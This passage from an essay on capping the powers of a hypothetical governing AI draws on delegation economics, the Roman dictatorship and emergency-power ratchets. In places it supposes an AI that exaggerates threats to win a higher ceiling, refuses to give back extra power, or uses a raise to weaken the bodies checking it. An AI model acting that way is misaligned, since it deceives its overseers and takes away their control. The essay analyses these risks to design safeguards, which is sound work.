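Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano had derived this kind of limit by 1991. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved that in this setting the communities can't do better with a more elaborate rule, even one that includes lotteries.

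The rule also applies in many cases where some severities are more likely than others. According to *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023), the best ceiling is then the response the principal would choose knowing only that the threat was severe enough for the ceiling to bind. The paper also confirms that a more biased agent should get less discretion.

A single upper limit is not always the best restriction. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that an unbroken range of permitted decisions is best when the two sides' preferences are close enough, but in other cases the principal may do better by leaving gaps. Suppose, for example, that threats come in only two sizes, 0 and 1, and the communities permit either no searches or a hundred. When there is no threat, an AI with a bias of 0.2 would like to make twenty searches, but it makes none because zero is closer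 to twenty than a hundred is. When the threat is 1, it makes a hundred, so the communities get exactly what they want in both cases.

*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) solves the general case for a few evenly spaced severities. In their model, unless the bias is so large that delegation is worthless, the best menu leaves out intermediate options, and the AI has to compromise. So if the communities recognise only a few grades of threat, they might permit a few fixed levels of response and forbid everything in between.

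### When the worst threat grows

Suppose new drones raise the worst possible threat from 1 to 1.5. The best ceiling rises from 0.8 to 1.3. To find the cost of failing to move it, one needs the communities' expected loss for any ceiling between *b* and *T* + *b*:

[*b*²(*K* − *b*) + (*b*³ + (*T* − *K*)³)/3] / *T*.

Above *T* + *b* the ceiling never binds, and the loss is simply *b*², or 0.04. With a bias of 0.2, the results are:

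| Worst possible threat | Loss with ceiling 0.8 | Loss with ceiling 1.3 | Extra loss from the wrong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| 1.5 | 0.094 | 0.033 | 0.061 |

Keeping the ceiling too low does almost six times as much harm as keeping it too high. An AI with too much room overshoots by only twenty searches, the full extent of its bias. An AI stuck at eighty searches when the communities need 150 falls seventy short, and the harm grows with the square of the error. On these numbers, the ratchet is the less harmful mistake. If the threat falls back to 1 and nobody lowers the ceiling, the communities lose 0.011.

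In practice, they have to decide before they know whether the threat has grown. Let *p* be the probability that it has. Raising the ceiling saves 0.061 with probability *p* and wastes 0.011 with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth doing if *p* is above 0.011/0.072, or about 15%.

So far, the worst a stronger AI can do is search twenty workshops too many. Earlier sections gave reasons to fear much worse, such as an AI that refuses to give the extra power back. Let *c* be the expected cost of an irreversible loss of control at the higher ceiling. The communities bear this risk whether or not the threat has really grown, so a raise pays only if

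*p* > (0.011 + *c*) / 0.072.

| Cost of the control risk, *c* | A raise pays if the probability that the threat has grown is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 29% |
| 0.02 | 43% |
| 0.04 | 71% |
| 0.061 or more | never |

These values of *c* are small, and even a slight chance of an irreversible disaster is enough to reach them. In this model, completely ignoring a threat of severity 1 causes a harm of 1. Suppose that permanently losing control of the AI would be a hundred times as bad, which is reasonable because the loss would continue long after the emergency ended. Then a one in ten thousand chance of this loss makes *c* equal to 0.01, and four in ten thousand makes it 0.04. A chance slightly above six in ten thousand rules out the raise even if everyone is certain about the drones.

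Suppose two delegates agree that there is a 50% chance the threat has grown, but one puts the chance of losing control at one in ten thousand and the other at four in ten thousand. The first should vote for the raise and the second against it. More intelligence about the drones won't settle their dispute unless it moves the 50% estimate a long way. Much of the argument over emergency raises is therefore likely to be about *c*, the chance of losing control, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate a probability that small for a machine that doesn't exist.

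The communities could also raise the ceiling part of the way. If the probability that the threat has grown is 15% and *c* is zero, the old ceiling and the full raise both have an expected loss of about 0.039, while a ceiling of 0.92 reduces it to about 0.037. Once the probability reaches about 25%, the full raise is better. If a higher ceiling increases the risk of losing control, a positive *c* strengthens the case for a small raise.

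### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation assumes above all that the AI obeys the ceiling. If the AI can exceed it, the communities lose 0.04 wherever they set it, plus whatever harm comes from losing control. Whether anyone can enforce a ceiling depends on what it limits and who controls the switches, as the previous section described. The model also caps the amount of intervention, while most real ceilings would cap an input to it, such as computing power, and eighty searches may not correspond to any particular number of processors.

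The formula also assumes that threats have a maximum severity. Suppose instead that severity has no maximum and follows an exponential distribution with an average of 0.5. With a bias of 0.2, the threats that make the ceiling bind then have an average severity 0.3 above the ceiling, however high the ceiling is. It is therefore always worth raising the ceiling a bit more, and the only reason to have one is *c*.

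Nobody is likely to know the AI's bias exactly either. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the average is still 0.2, but the best ceiling falls from 0.80 to about 0.78, because large biases do disproportionate harm. The communities might try to learn the bias by offering the AI a choice between different sets of limits. But *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that one cap for every possible agent is best if the principal dislikes large errors strongly enough.

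The bias might also change with the ceiling. If an AI strong enough to meet the new threat had a bias of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the best ceiling after the threat grew would be 1.1, not 1.3.

The last assumption is that the AI knows how severe each threat is without investigating. Ball and Gao instead let the agent decide how much effort to put into investigation. An agent with little freedom has little reason to investigate, because it can't act on what it learns. If the agent's bias is small, the principal does best to keep a cap and also forbid the decision the agent would make if it had learned nothing. An AI with a bias of 0.2 that had learned nothing would make seventy searches, so the communities might forbid numbers close to seventy. Ball and Gao also found that a slightly biased agent can be better for the principal than an unbiased one, because the principal loses less by punishing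 ignorance. It's unclear whether an AI would skimp on investigation as a manager might, although any computing power it uses to investigate is unavailable for anything else.

### Why the AI's own reports are weak evidence

Instead of delegating, the communities could ask the AI how severe the threat is and choose the response themselves. But an AI that wants more intervention has a reason to exaggerate, and the communities know this, so they discount what it tells them.

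Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that in equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the expert's report reveals only which of several ranges the true severity lies in. The communities respond as if the severity were at the midpoint of that range, since that is the average severity within it.

Each range must be wider than the one below it, because the AI must be indifferent between the lower report and the higher one when a threat is exactly on the border. Its favourite response, which is *b* above the border, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints of the two ranges. This requires the upper range to be 4*b* wider than the lower one.

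With *b* = 0.2, each range must be 0.8 wider than the one below it. When *T* = 1, only two ranges fit, from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 1. The communities make five searches after a "low" report and fifty-five after a "high" one, and they hear "high" 90% of the time. An AI could credibly use three grades only if its bias were below about 0.083. When *b* is 0.25 or more, even two ranges don't fit, and a single report conveys nothing.

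Longer conversations can do slightly better. Goltsman and colleagues note that several rounds of talk can transmit some information up to a bias of about 0.35, and that a neutral mediator can extract some up to 0.5. The mediator hears the AI's report in private, makes it less precise, and sometimes recommends a low response regardless of the report. Exaggeration then works only some of the time, so the AI has less to gain from it. The communities can still ignore the recommendation.

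For *T* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Communities' expected loss |
|---|---|
| Communities choose without any report | 0.083 |
| AI reports once and communities choose | 0.061 |
| AI reports through the best possible mediator | 0.053 |
| AI acts with no ceiling | 0.040 |
| AI acts under a ceiling of 0.8 | 0.029 |

If there is no risk of losing control, the communities do better even with an AI that has no ceiling than with one that only gives advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that delegating a decision beats asking for advice, provided the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the principal's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This supports letting the AI act freely below a fixed ceiling instead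 of making it seek approval for each search. Like the table, this argument ignores *c*.

A request for a higher ceiling deserves even less trust than a report about one threat. When the AI reports on a particular group of drone builders, it wants the communities to overreact only up to a point, and this limit makes two grades of report possible. Its preference for a higher ceiling has no such limit, because it can always do less than the ceiling allows. If the worst threat is still 1, an unnecessary raise from 0.8 to 1.3 reduces the AI's expected loss by about 0.021 and increases the communities' by 0.011. The AI would therefore claim that the threat had grown whether or not it had, and the communities would learn nothing from the claim. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a similar limit for experts whose preferences don't depend on the facts. Such an expert can be informative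 only if it is indifferent between all the messages it sends, and an AI that strictly prefers the higher ceiling is not indifferent.

The AI may still be honest, if its builders made it so, and its reports would then be more informative than the model implies. But the communities can't tell from the reports alone whether it is honest. They need evidence beyond the AI's word, such as captured drones or readings from sensors it doesn't run, or a way to penalize it for false alarms. A later section discusses who should certify such evidence.

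### Would the AI want more capability?

The delegation model implies that a biased AI wants more room to act. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans examines whether an AI would also want more power in general. He starts from Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Gans places this AI in what economists call a jungle economy, where stronger agents take resources from weaker ones and nobody enforces property rights. The AI can spend resources on becoming stronger. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps going until it is the strongest agent and holds all the resources. The same motive could lead a governing AI to resist a cut in its resources.

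Gans then argues that the AI might stop itself. He assumes that an AI can only improve itself by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that becoming more powerful requires one that specialises in accumulating power. The paperclip AI would then face the same problem as its makers, because the new AI would be stronger than its creator, have a different goal, and want resources its creator was using. Since the paperclip AI expects to end up with no paperclips, it doesn't switch the new AI on. It would still switch on a research AI that found better ways of making paperclips, because that AI would have no power to take anything.

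For a governing AI, the argument's implications depend on the kind of ceiling. Fifty more processors make the same AI stronger without creating a rival. A newer model might have different goals, so the governing AI would face the problem Gans describes if it were replaced by one. If he is right, the AI might ask for more computing power while opposing an upgrade to its successor. The communities therefore couldn't assume from its reluctance to be upgraded that it would be content with 100 units.

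Gans discusses two ways the argument could fail. First, the AI might be better than humans at giving its offspring the right goal, such as gathering resources and handing them back. He doubts this would help, because an offspring unsure whether it had finished would keep accumulating power and would be too strong for its creator to stop. Second, an AI might be able to improve itself directly while remaining committed to its old goals. Gans takes this possibility more seriously but leaves open whether an AI could do it. If it could, it would have no separate offspring to fear, and the original argument for seeking power would apply again. His result is also about an AI deciding whether to improve itself, so an AI that wouldn't build a stronger rival may still refuse to give up power it already has.

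### Limits with a costly way out

Economists who study central banks and public budgets have looked at limits that people can exceed at a price.

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) gives the classic version. A government appoints a central banker who cares more about low inflation than the public does, but it keeps the power to overrule the banker at some harm to itself. In ordinary times that harm would outweigh the benefit, so the banker acts freely. When a severe crisis makes overruling worthwhile, the banker gives way just enough to avoid it, so the government rarely has to use its power.

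In the workshop example, suppose the ceiling stays at 0.8, but the communities can lift it for a single threat whose severity they have confirmed from other evidence. Lifting it carries a penalty of 0.1. Once the ceiling is lifted, the AI overshoots by its usual 0.2, so the communities' total loss is 0.14. They would lift the ceiling only for threats above about 1.17, or above 1 if there were no penalty. If the AI could lift the ceiling itself and bore the same penalty, it would do so for threats above about 0.92. The penalty would have to be more than three times as large to raise the AI's threshold to 1.17.

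Public budgets are a closer parallel, because there the biased party asks for permission to exceed the limit. Coate's *Optimal Fiscal Limits* studies a politician who may want to spend more than the voters do. The voters set a spending limit before they know exactly what they will need, and the politician must get their approval to exceed it. In *Optimal fiscal limits with overrides*, Coate and Milton (2019) apply the idea to taxes and find that citizens can gain from a further limit on the override.

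Citizens can always vote no, but they often have to choose between the old limit and whatever the politician proposes. Suppose everyone knows that a threat has a severity of 1 and the ceiling is 0.7. The communities would rather make 120 searches than the 70 that the ceiling allows, so the AI can propose 120, the number it prefers, and win the vote. If the ceiling had been 0.9, they would have rejected anything above 110. A very low baseline ceiling can therefore leave the communities with more intervention than a moderate one, because they will accept a worse proposal to escape it. A rule that no emergency raise may take the ceiling above 1.1 would protect them in both cases.

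All these schemes require someone to make the AI pay the price or respect the vote. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, Halac and Yared (2019) study fiscal rules when the available penalties are limited and hurt society as well as the government that broke the rule. They find that, under certain conditions, the best rule is still a plain limit with the largest available penalty for any breach. The government should break the limit in an extreme crisis only if penalties are weak and such crises are rare. Punishing a governing AI raises the same problem, since cutting its processors would also leave the communities with less protection.

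If no outsider can impose a penalty, the only deterrent in Halac and Yared's model is that a breach leads to a period of overspending, which everyone would rather avoid. They mention Chile, where the government broke its budget rule in 2009 and the next administration continued to ignore it.

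## What does the Roman dictatorship teach about granting exceptional power for a limited time?

For about three centuries, the Roman Republic met emergencies by giving one man, the dictator, extra power to carry out one task. Almost every dictator gave the power back when he had finished. The office then fell out of use for 120 years, until two generals, Sulla and Caesar, revived it to remake the state. The people around the early dictators probably did more than a time limit to make them step down. Other officials kept their posts, the soldiers were also voters, and fellow nobles could advance or ruin a dictator's career. A governing AI would have no career to protect, but communities could recreate some of the other conditions.

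### How Rome appointed a dictator

Roman voters elected two consuls each year to head the government and command the armies. The Senate, a council of nobles, advised them but could not give them orders. Rome had no written constitution, so historians have to work out the rules from what officials did. The historian Mark Wilson, in *Dictator* (2021), counts at least 85 uses of the dictatorship. Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, an online series of history essays, reconstructs its procedure.

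The process of appointing a dictator began when the Senate advised the consuls to name one. The consuls could refuse, but Devereaux knows of only one year in which they did, 431 BC. The tribunes of the plebs, officials who protected ordinary citizens, then forced the consuls to comply.

One consul chose the dictator, and he could name anyone except himself. If both consuls were in Rome and disagreed about who should choose, they drew lots. According to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's review of *Dictator* (2022), the consul named the dictator alone, at night and in silence, perhaps to mark the office as separate from all the others. His choice could be valid even if it was a bad one. In 249 BC the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher, angry that the Senate wanted a dictator after his military failure, named one of his former slaves. The outcry forced the man to resign, but his name stayed on the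 official list because the appointment was valid.

Each dictator had a stated task, or *causa*. Most often it was a military campaign, but it could also be holding elections while the consuls were away, performing a religious rite or ending unrest. Once, it was refilling the Senate after the defeat at Cannae. An old assembly then confirmed the dictator's power of command. Devereaux knows of no case in which it refused, and the vote may have been optional. The dictator also chose a deputy, the master of the horse, whom he could not dismiss.

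The dictator served while the consuls and other officials stayed in office. He outranked them but needed their cooperation. When he had finished his task, he resigned, and his deputy's post ended too. Cincinnatus, the most famous dictator, resigned after fifteen days in 458 BC. Either he or a relative was dictator in 439 and resigned after twenty-one days.

A dictator's power also had limits while it lasted. He could take money from the treasury only with the Senate's permission. He could propose laws, but an assembly had to pass them. He had to keep to his task. In 494 BC Manius Valerius defeated a foreign enemy and then urged the Senate to compromise with the common people. When the senators refused, he told them that his powers did not let him settle the quarrel, and resigned.

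Lucius Manlius was less scrupulous. In 363 BC he became dictator to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a rite against plague, but then began raising an army for a war. The historian Livy writes that all the tribunes opposed him. He resigned before he could march and faced prosecution the following year.

A dictator's task could still grow. Wilson found that some dictators received a second task, usually a military one, and others went on to hold elections or propose laws. The Senate could approve such additions, but a dictator who took on a new task on his own initiative, as Manlius did, met resistance.

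The tribunes' power to check a dictator is less clear. Some ancient writers say that nobody could appeal to them against a dictator. Others describe appeals against dictators, and tribunes who threatened to veto elections a dictator was holding. Devereaux says the tribunes were outside the dictator's control and thinks they would have blocked any attempt to seize power. The Manlius story, if true, supports him.

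### A good record on thin evidence

Devereaux finds that none of the roughly 85 dictators up to 202 BC seized the state or took part in a major violent uprising. The Bryn Mawr review reports that, in the 66 cases available to Wilson, only one dictator tried to stay beyond his mandate.

These numbers overstate how well the office was tested. During the first two wars with Carthage, about twenty of the dictators held office solely to run elections. They had no army to give up, so their resignations are weak evidence of whether a general would resign.

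The sources are also late. Livy wrote about 175 years after the last of these dictators and nearly five centuries after the first. Alejandro Díaz Fernández (2023) observes in *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator. The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship* that most of the ancient writers interpreted the old office in light of the careers of Sulla and Caesar. Official lists also include four years with a dictator and no consuls, and most historians regard these years as later inventions. Wilson therefore trusts detailed stories about particular dictators more than general descriptions of the office, such as Cicero's, which was largely a proposal for an ideal republic.

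The record is most reliable in showing that no dictator managed to keep power, because that would have ended the yearly elections, and they continued. It is much less reliable about failed attempts. Later Romans admired men like Cincinnatus and had good reason to remember them.

### A time limit or a finished task?

According to many accounts, a dictator could serve for at most six months. Devereaux says he served for six months or until he had finished his task, whichever came first. The ancient historians Livy and Dionysius say the limit applied to the first dictators. Cassius Dio also gives the limit in *Roman History*, but he wrote more than four centuries after the office fell out of regular use, and the limit appears in a speech he wrote for a senator debating Pompey's command against pirates.

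Wilson thinks the six-month limit may have bound the earliest dictators but then lapsed, because they set the example of leaving as soon as the job was done. Some later dictators stayed longer. He adds that Sulla, who also stayed longer, would not have risked breaking a binding rule and making all his acts invalid. This last argument is weak because Sulla, who had an army and a special law without an end date, had little to fear from an old custom.

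One story from Livy can support either side. In 216 BC Marcus Fabius Buteo, the dictator who refilled the Senate, objected to receiving power for six months. His objection would be strange if every dictator had a six-month term. But Livy has him object only to giving six months to a dictator without a military task, which suggests that dictators with one did get six months.

The two views differ less in practice than they seem to, because most dictators left office long before six months were up. If Wilson is right, however, Rome relied mainly on the end of the task to end a dictator's power. That works when everyone can see that the task is over, as Romans could when an invading army went home. In the drone emergency, the communities might not know whether the hostile group had given up or had hidden its workshops, and the AI would supply much of the evidence. They would then also need a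 fixed end date, and whether such dates work in modern law is a separate question.

### Why dictators left

Devereaux argues that a dictator had no means of staying in office after his term. Other officials could stop cooperating, the tribunes could obstruct him, and he could not rewrite the laws by himself. His soldiers were citizens called up for a campaign, so to keep power with their help he would have had to persuade voters to abolish their own assemblies. He was also unlikely to command them long enough to win their personal loyalty. A dictator who solved a crisis quickly and resigned early gained a reputation that helped him afterwards.

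Wilson puts more weight on custom. As Díaz Fernández summarises him, the Senate and people trusted the consul to choose the right man, and everyone trusted that man to resign, although no law created this trust. Wilson also thinks a dictator stood alone before the community without a loyal army, but the Bryn Mawr reviewer considers this debatable.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but they apply differently to an AI. Communities can take away an AI's means of staying in power, for example by keeping control of its processors, but it is much harder to give it a Roman noble's wish to be remembered well. Corrigibility would have to lead the AI to give up power, as custom led Roman dictators to do.

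### How Rome stopped using the office

Rome's last regular dictator took office in 202 BC, near the end of the Second Punic War against Hannibal. The consuls then stopped naming dictators, but not because anyone had abused the office.

According to the Bryn Mawr review, Wilson's main explanation is that the nobles preferred to manage crises together, through the Senate, instead of trusting one man. The Senate could also extend a general's command beyond his year in office, which was more convenient than appointing a dictator because it allowed several experienced commanders at once, each with his own task. This suited distant wars that lasted for years. With other generals abroad, one consul could stay in Rome and hold the elections. When Spartacus's slave revolt threatened Rome, the Senate sent one commander after another, on ordinary or extended terms, and Díaz Fernández notes that apparently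 nobody asked for a dictator.

A dictator was expected to step down, but the Senate could keep extending a general's command. In his *Discourses on Livy*, written around 1517, Niccolò Machiavelli named these extensions as one of two causes of the Republic's fall. Fewer men learned to command, and soldiers who served under one general for years began to follow him instead of the Senate.

By 121 BC there was also serious political violence inside Rome, which had no police force. The Senate responded with a new kind of decree, which historians call the *senatus consultum ultimum*, or final decree. In it, the senators urged the consuls to make sure the state came to no harm. The Senate had no authority to suspend the laws, so in effect the senators were promising political support to a consul who broke them.

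The consul Lucius Opimius used the first such decree to attack the reformer Gaius Gracchus and his followers, and his men killed many of them. A tribune prosecuted him the next year, but the court acquitted him. In 63 BC the consul Cicero executed captured conspirators without a trial. The Senate voted him immunity, but in 58 BC a hostile tribune passed a law that drove him into exile.

A consul named a dictator for a particular task, and the exceptional power was meant to end when that task was done. The senators who passed the decree set no such task. They left the limits to be argued over in court or in politics after people had been killed. Two consuls who had killed citizens without trial met opposite fates, so a later consul could not learn from their cases what he was allowed to do.

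### Sulla and Caesar

Sulla captured Rome in a civil war in 82 BC. One consul was dead and the other had fled, so neither could name a dictator. Sulla had the Senate choose an interrex, a temporary official whose only job was to hold elections, and then made this official propose a law appointing Sulla dictator. The assembly passed the law after Sulla's soldiers had killed thousands of his opponents.

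A law made Sulla dictator to reform the constitution, and he would decide when he had finished. He could also execute people without trial and make laws without an assembly. The Romans may have used a law to appoint a dictator once before, in 217 BC, but not for this task.

Caesar became dictator several times between 49 and 44 BC, during and after another civil war. His first dictatorship lasted eleven days, and he used it mainly to hold elections. The next lasted about a year. In 46 BC he received the office for a ten-year term, and early in 44 BC he received it with no end date.

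| Safeguard | Usual practice up to 202 BC | Sulla | Caesar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the process | The Senate gave advice | Sulla, after capturing Rome | Caesar and his supporters, during a civil war |
| Who chose the dictator | A consul | An assembly, under threat | Friendly officials, and later the Senate |
| What he had to do | One limited task | Reform the constitution | At first hold elections, later rule the empire |
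| When he had to leave | When he had finished, perhaps within six months | When he decided that he had finished | Later and later, and finally on no set date |
| Who his soldiers were | Citizens on a short campaign | Veterans loyal to him | Veterans loyal to him |

Sulla bypassed the safeguards at the start of a dictatorship, while Caesar mainly removed the one at the end. Devereaux thinks both men held a new office with an old name. Wilson judges Sulla less harshly because he thinks Sulla tried to follow the early dictators. Sulla did resign when he considered his work complete, after somewhere between one and three years. Wilson even allows that Caesar might have resigned one day, since his title could mean "uninterrupted" rather than "for life", but his enemies murdered him within two months of his taking it.

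Sulla's resignation did not undo what he had done. He had greatly weakened the tribunes, the officials best placed to obstruct a later dictator, and they did not recover their powers until 70 BC. He had also shown other generals that an army could capture Rome. A governing AI could similarly use a raised ceiling of 150 units to weaken the bodies meant to check it, then return to 100.

After Caesar's death, his former deputy Mark Antony had the dictatorship abolished. In 22 BC the Romans offered it to Augustus, Caesar's heir, who refused because he had found other ways to rule. Abolishing the office had removed the title without blocking those other ways.

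### Machiavelli, Rousseau, Rossiter and Schmitt

Machiavelli also defended the old dictatorship. He argued that republics decide slowly, and that one with no lawful way to act quickly must either perish or break its own laws. He warned that once people are used to breaking the laws for good reasons, others will break them for bad ones. The final decree seems to support his argument.

Machiavelli also compared the dictators with ten men to whom, according to tradition, Rome gave full power to write its laws in 451 BC. Their successors refused to leave office. Like the dictators, they had received their power lawfully, but they had it for at least a year, and the Romans had suspended the consuls and tribunes during that time. He thought a dictator was safe because his power was brief and other officials were still there to watch him.

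In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau allowed a dictator to suspend the laws for a while but never to make new ones. He wanted a short term that nobody could extend, so that the dictator had time to deal with the emergency but not to plan anything else. He believed Rome had limited its dictators to six months for this reason. If Wilson is right, Rousseau was mostly mistaken about Rome, but his advice may still be good.

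The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter studied Rome and four modern democracies in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He thought that democracies needed exceptional powers in a crisis, and set out eleven conditions for using them. Two of these were that the people who will hold the power must not decide when the emergency begins or when it ends. The Roman procedure met the first condition but usually failed the second, since the dictator ended it himself by resigning. For a governing AI, it is safer to follow Rossiter and have someone else decide when the emergency ends.

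In a 1921 book, the German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, distinguished two forms of dictatorship. A commissarial dictator suspends the constitution to protect it, then returns power to the old institutions. A sovereign dictator removes the constitution so that a new one can replace it. Most of the early Roman dictators were clearly commissarial. Sulla is harder to classify, because he rewrote the constitution but claimed to be restoring it, and later gave up his office. This ambiguity is a reason to ban certain acts outright, whatever their purpose. During an emergency raise, for example, the communities could forbid any change to the rules that govern the ceiling, even one that the AI presented as a repair.

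### What could carry over to an AI

Rost calls the Roman dictator the closest historical parallel to a corrigible AI, because a dictator who might have resisted correction accepted limits on his power. He argues that the office worked because the dictator's advantage over everyone else was bounded, he belonged to a community that expected him to return to normal life, and he would have suffered politically if he had refused. Rost argues that a radically more capable AI would undermine all three conditions at once, because each depends on people being able to monitor, judge and punish whoever holds power.

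Rost also writes that the Senate appointed the dictator and that the six-month limit was strict. Both statements are doubtful, but his argument depends instead on the size of the AI's advantage, which a low baseline ceiling would be meant to keep small.

The greatest danger would therefore come during an emergency raise, for which the Roman case is a poor guide. Becoming dictator gave a man more authority but did not increase his abilities. Going from 100 to 150 units could make the AI itself more capable, perhaps including better able to keep the extra units. Rome is better evidence for temporarily widening what an AI is allowed to do than for temporarily making it more capable.

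Several features of the dictatorship could carry over to a governing AI without relying on the AI's character. The forty communities could let one body request a higher ceiling and another approve it, with no vote for the AI in either. They could write down a single task and an outcome that people can check for themselves. They could also keep control of the electricity, as the Senate kept control of the treasury, and keep their own patrols and courts working throughout.

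Other authorities that can check an emergency power can also get in its way. In 217 BC the Roman people gave the deputy of Quintus Fabius Maximus power equal to the dictator's, and Fabius soon had to rescue the deputy from a defeat.

The social safeguards would be much harder to copy. An AI doesn't need votes for its next office, and the threat of disgrace or exile wouldn't deter it unless its builders had made it care about such things. Its robots would probably obey any order, whereas a dictator's soldiers could refuse to march on their own city. The communities could regain some of this protection by requiring human crews for the most dangerous equipment.

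Rome also chose about seventy different men for its 85 dictatorships, so one dictator's ambition did not carry over to the next. The communities, however, would be raising the ceiling of the same AI each time. Any hidden fault in it would be present every time, and the AI might remember what it had learned from earlier raises.

Even if every Roman dictatorship had been a fair test, 85 would be too few to show that the risk was low enough. If each had carried a 3.5% chance of a seizure, Rome would still have had about a 5% chance of avoiding them all. In the earlier example, where losing control was a hundred times as bad as ignoring the threat, a chance slightly above 0.06% was enough to rule out a raise. To show with the same confidence that the risk was below that level, Rome would have needed about 5,000 dictatorships without a seizure, which would have taken more than 17,000 years at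 its actual rate.

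## Do exceptional powers come back down in modern states?

In the Roman Republic, a dictatorship ended when one man left office. A modern government in an emergency hires staff, passes laws and spends money, and much of this can remain after the danger has passed. Modern governments do end many of their emergencies, but whether they also give up the powers depends heavily on who can end the emergency, and on whether the person using the powers can remove that person or body.

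### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the upward ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that the American federal government takes on new powers in each great crisis and afterwards gives up only some of them, so it enters each crisis with more power than it had before the last one. According to the Independent Institute, a think tank that promotes his work, the federal government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 by conventional measures.

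Four mechanisms could keep the level from falling all the way back, and American history has examples of each.

The first is new agencies, such as the War Finance Corporation, which Congress set up in 1918 to lend money to war industries. When the war ended, the corporation began lending to exporters and farmers. In 1932 it became the model for another public lender, which lasted into the 1950s.

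Emergency measures also create beneficiaries. New York's rent controls began during the Second World War and still cover a few tenants. Those tenants would lose a lot if the controls ended, while the people who might gain are scattered and may not know that they would.

Exceptional powers can also set precedents for later governments. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act for the First World War, and President Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in 1933 to close every bank in the country in peacetime. A precedent can survive even when the government gives up the power completely. The United States closed the camps in which it had held Japanese Americans, but the Supreme Court had upheld their removal from the West Coast in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Justice Robert Jackson warned in his dissent that the principle would remain like a "loaded weapon" for any later official who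 could plausibly claim an emergency. The court did not disown the ruling until 2018.

Finally, people come to expect more from their government. Higgs gives this a large role. According to the F. A. Hayek Program, a research centre sympathetic to him, he thinks a crisis makes government permanently larger only if the prevailing ideology allows it. The depression of the 1890s was severe, but President Grover Cleveland's government resisted most demands to intervene, and government grew little afterwards.

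Many exceptional powers do come back down. The American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later, and rationing and most price controls soon ended. But transfers, such as pensions and benefits, followed a different pattern. Their share of federal spending fell when the war began and defence's share rose. When defence's share later fell, the transfer share rose by more for each point than it had fallen earlier. One part of the budget can therefore ratchet up without this being visible in total spending.

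Higgs cares more about what the government has authority to do than about how much it spends. When a 2014 Econlib discussion of his thesis partly addressed whether spending returns to its trend, he complained that it had strayed from his claim. His focus on authority makes the thesis harder to test, because authority has no unit of measurement.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without the crises. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet its government grew larger relative to its economy than the American one. Sweden did go through the Depression, so the comparison doesn't refute Higgs, but it suggests that something besides war makes governments grow. Some of his followers' examples have a similar weakness. Contributors to a symposium described by the Independent Institute count the federal government's funding of Covid-19 vaccines after the emergency ended as a ratchet,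 but people were still catching Covid-19, which could also explain the funding.

### Posner and Vermeule's objections

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) criticize lawyers' version of the theory, in which each emergency leaves the executive with more power and citizens with fewer protections. They argue that it lacks a mechanism that would let powers rise but stop them from falling. They also argue that it requires people to be oddly irrational, because legislators who know that emergency powers tend to stay should take this into account before granting them.

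Posner and Vermeule add that long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than repeated emergencies do. They also point out that individual rights may have expanded over the same period, which a theory of steady loss would not predict.

The four mechanisms above answer part of the first objection, because an agency with staff and grateful clients is easier to create than to abolish. Rational people can also knowingly accept a ratchet that they will later regret. In the delegation model with the drones, the communities lost 0.061 by failing to raise the ceiling for a real threat, and 0.011 for each quiet period in which they left it too high. If they had to choose between no raise and one that would not be reversed, they would still vote for the raise if at most five quiet periods followed the emergency, because the losses from those periods would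 total 0.055 after five and 0.066 after six. This calculation leaves out the risk of losing control, which would make them more reluctant.

A power that outlasts an emergency may also be worth keeping. *Emergencies and Political Change* (Posner and Vermeule, 2004) replies to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, who had noted that emergencies supply new information. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, showed that airport security had wrongly assumed hijackers would not kill themselves, so stricter checks would have made sense afterwards even if nobody had panicked. The paper also credits emergencies with the abolition of slavery in America, social security, and votes for women and soldiers.

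A ratchet is hard to detect because a ceiling can stay up for a good reason. If the communities learn from the drone emergency that the worst possible threat is 1.5 and always was, they should keep the higher ceiling. A ceiling that stays up is a ratchet only if it stays up for some other reason. Vermeule (2008) usefully asks whether executives receive more power in an emergency than rational legislators would give them. Answering this requires some idea of the right amount of power, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about whether a ratchet exists.

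### Do emergencies erode democracy?

The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 to see whether states of emergency went with autocratization, a decline in a country's democratic qualities. *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), the first version of their paper, found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75%.

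Both figures compare two risks, so they do not mean that three emergencies in four end badly. If a democracy had a 2% chance of beginning to erode in an ordinary year, a 75% increase would raise that chance to 3.5%.

The evidence on erosion comes from V-Dem, a Gothenburg-based research project that asks more than 3,000 experts to rate countries. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), an article by the two researchers about the first version of their study, reports 54 cases in these ratings in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. The researchers combined these cases with two lists of declared emergencies and controlled for other influences on democracy, such as economic development and inequality.

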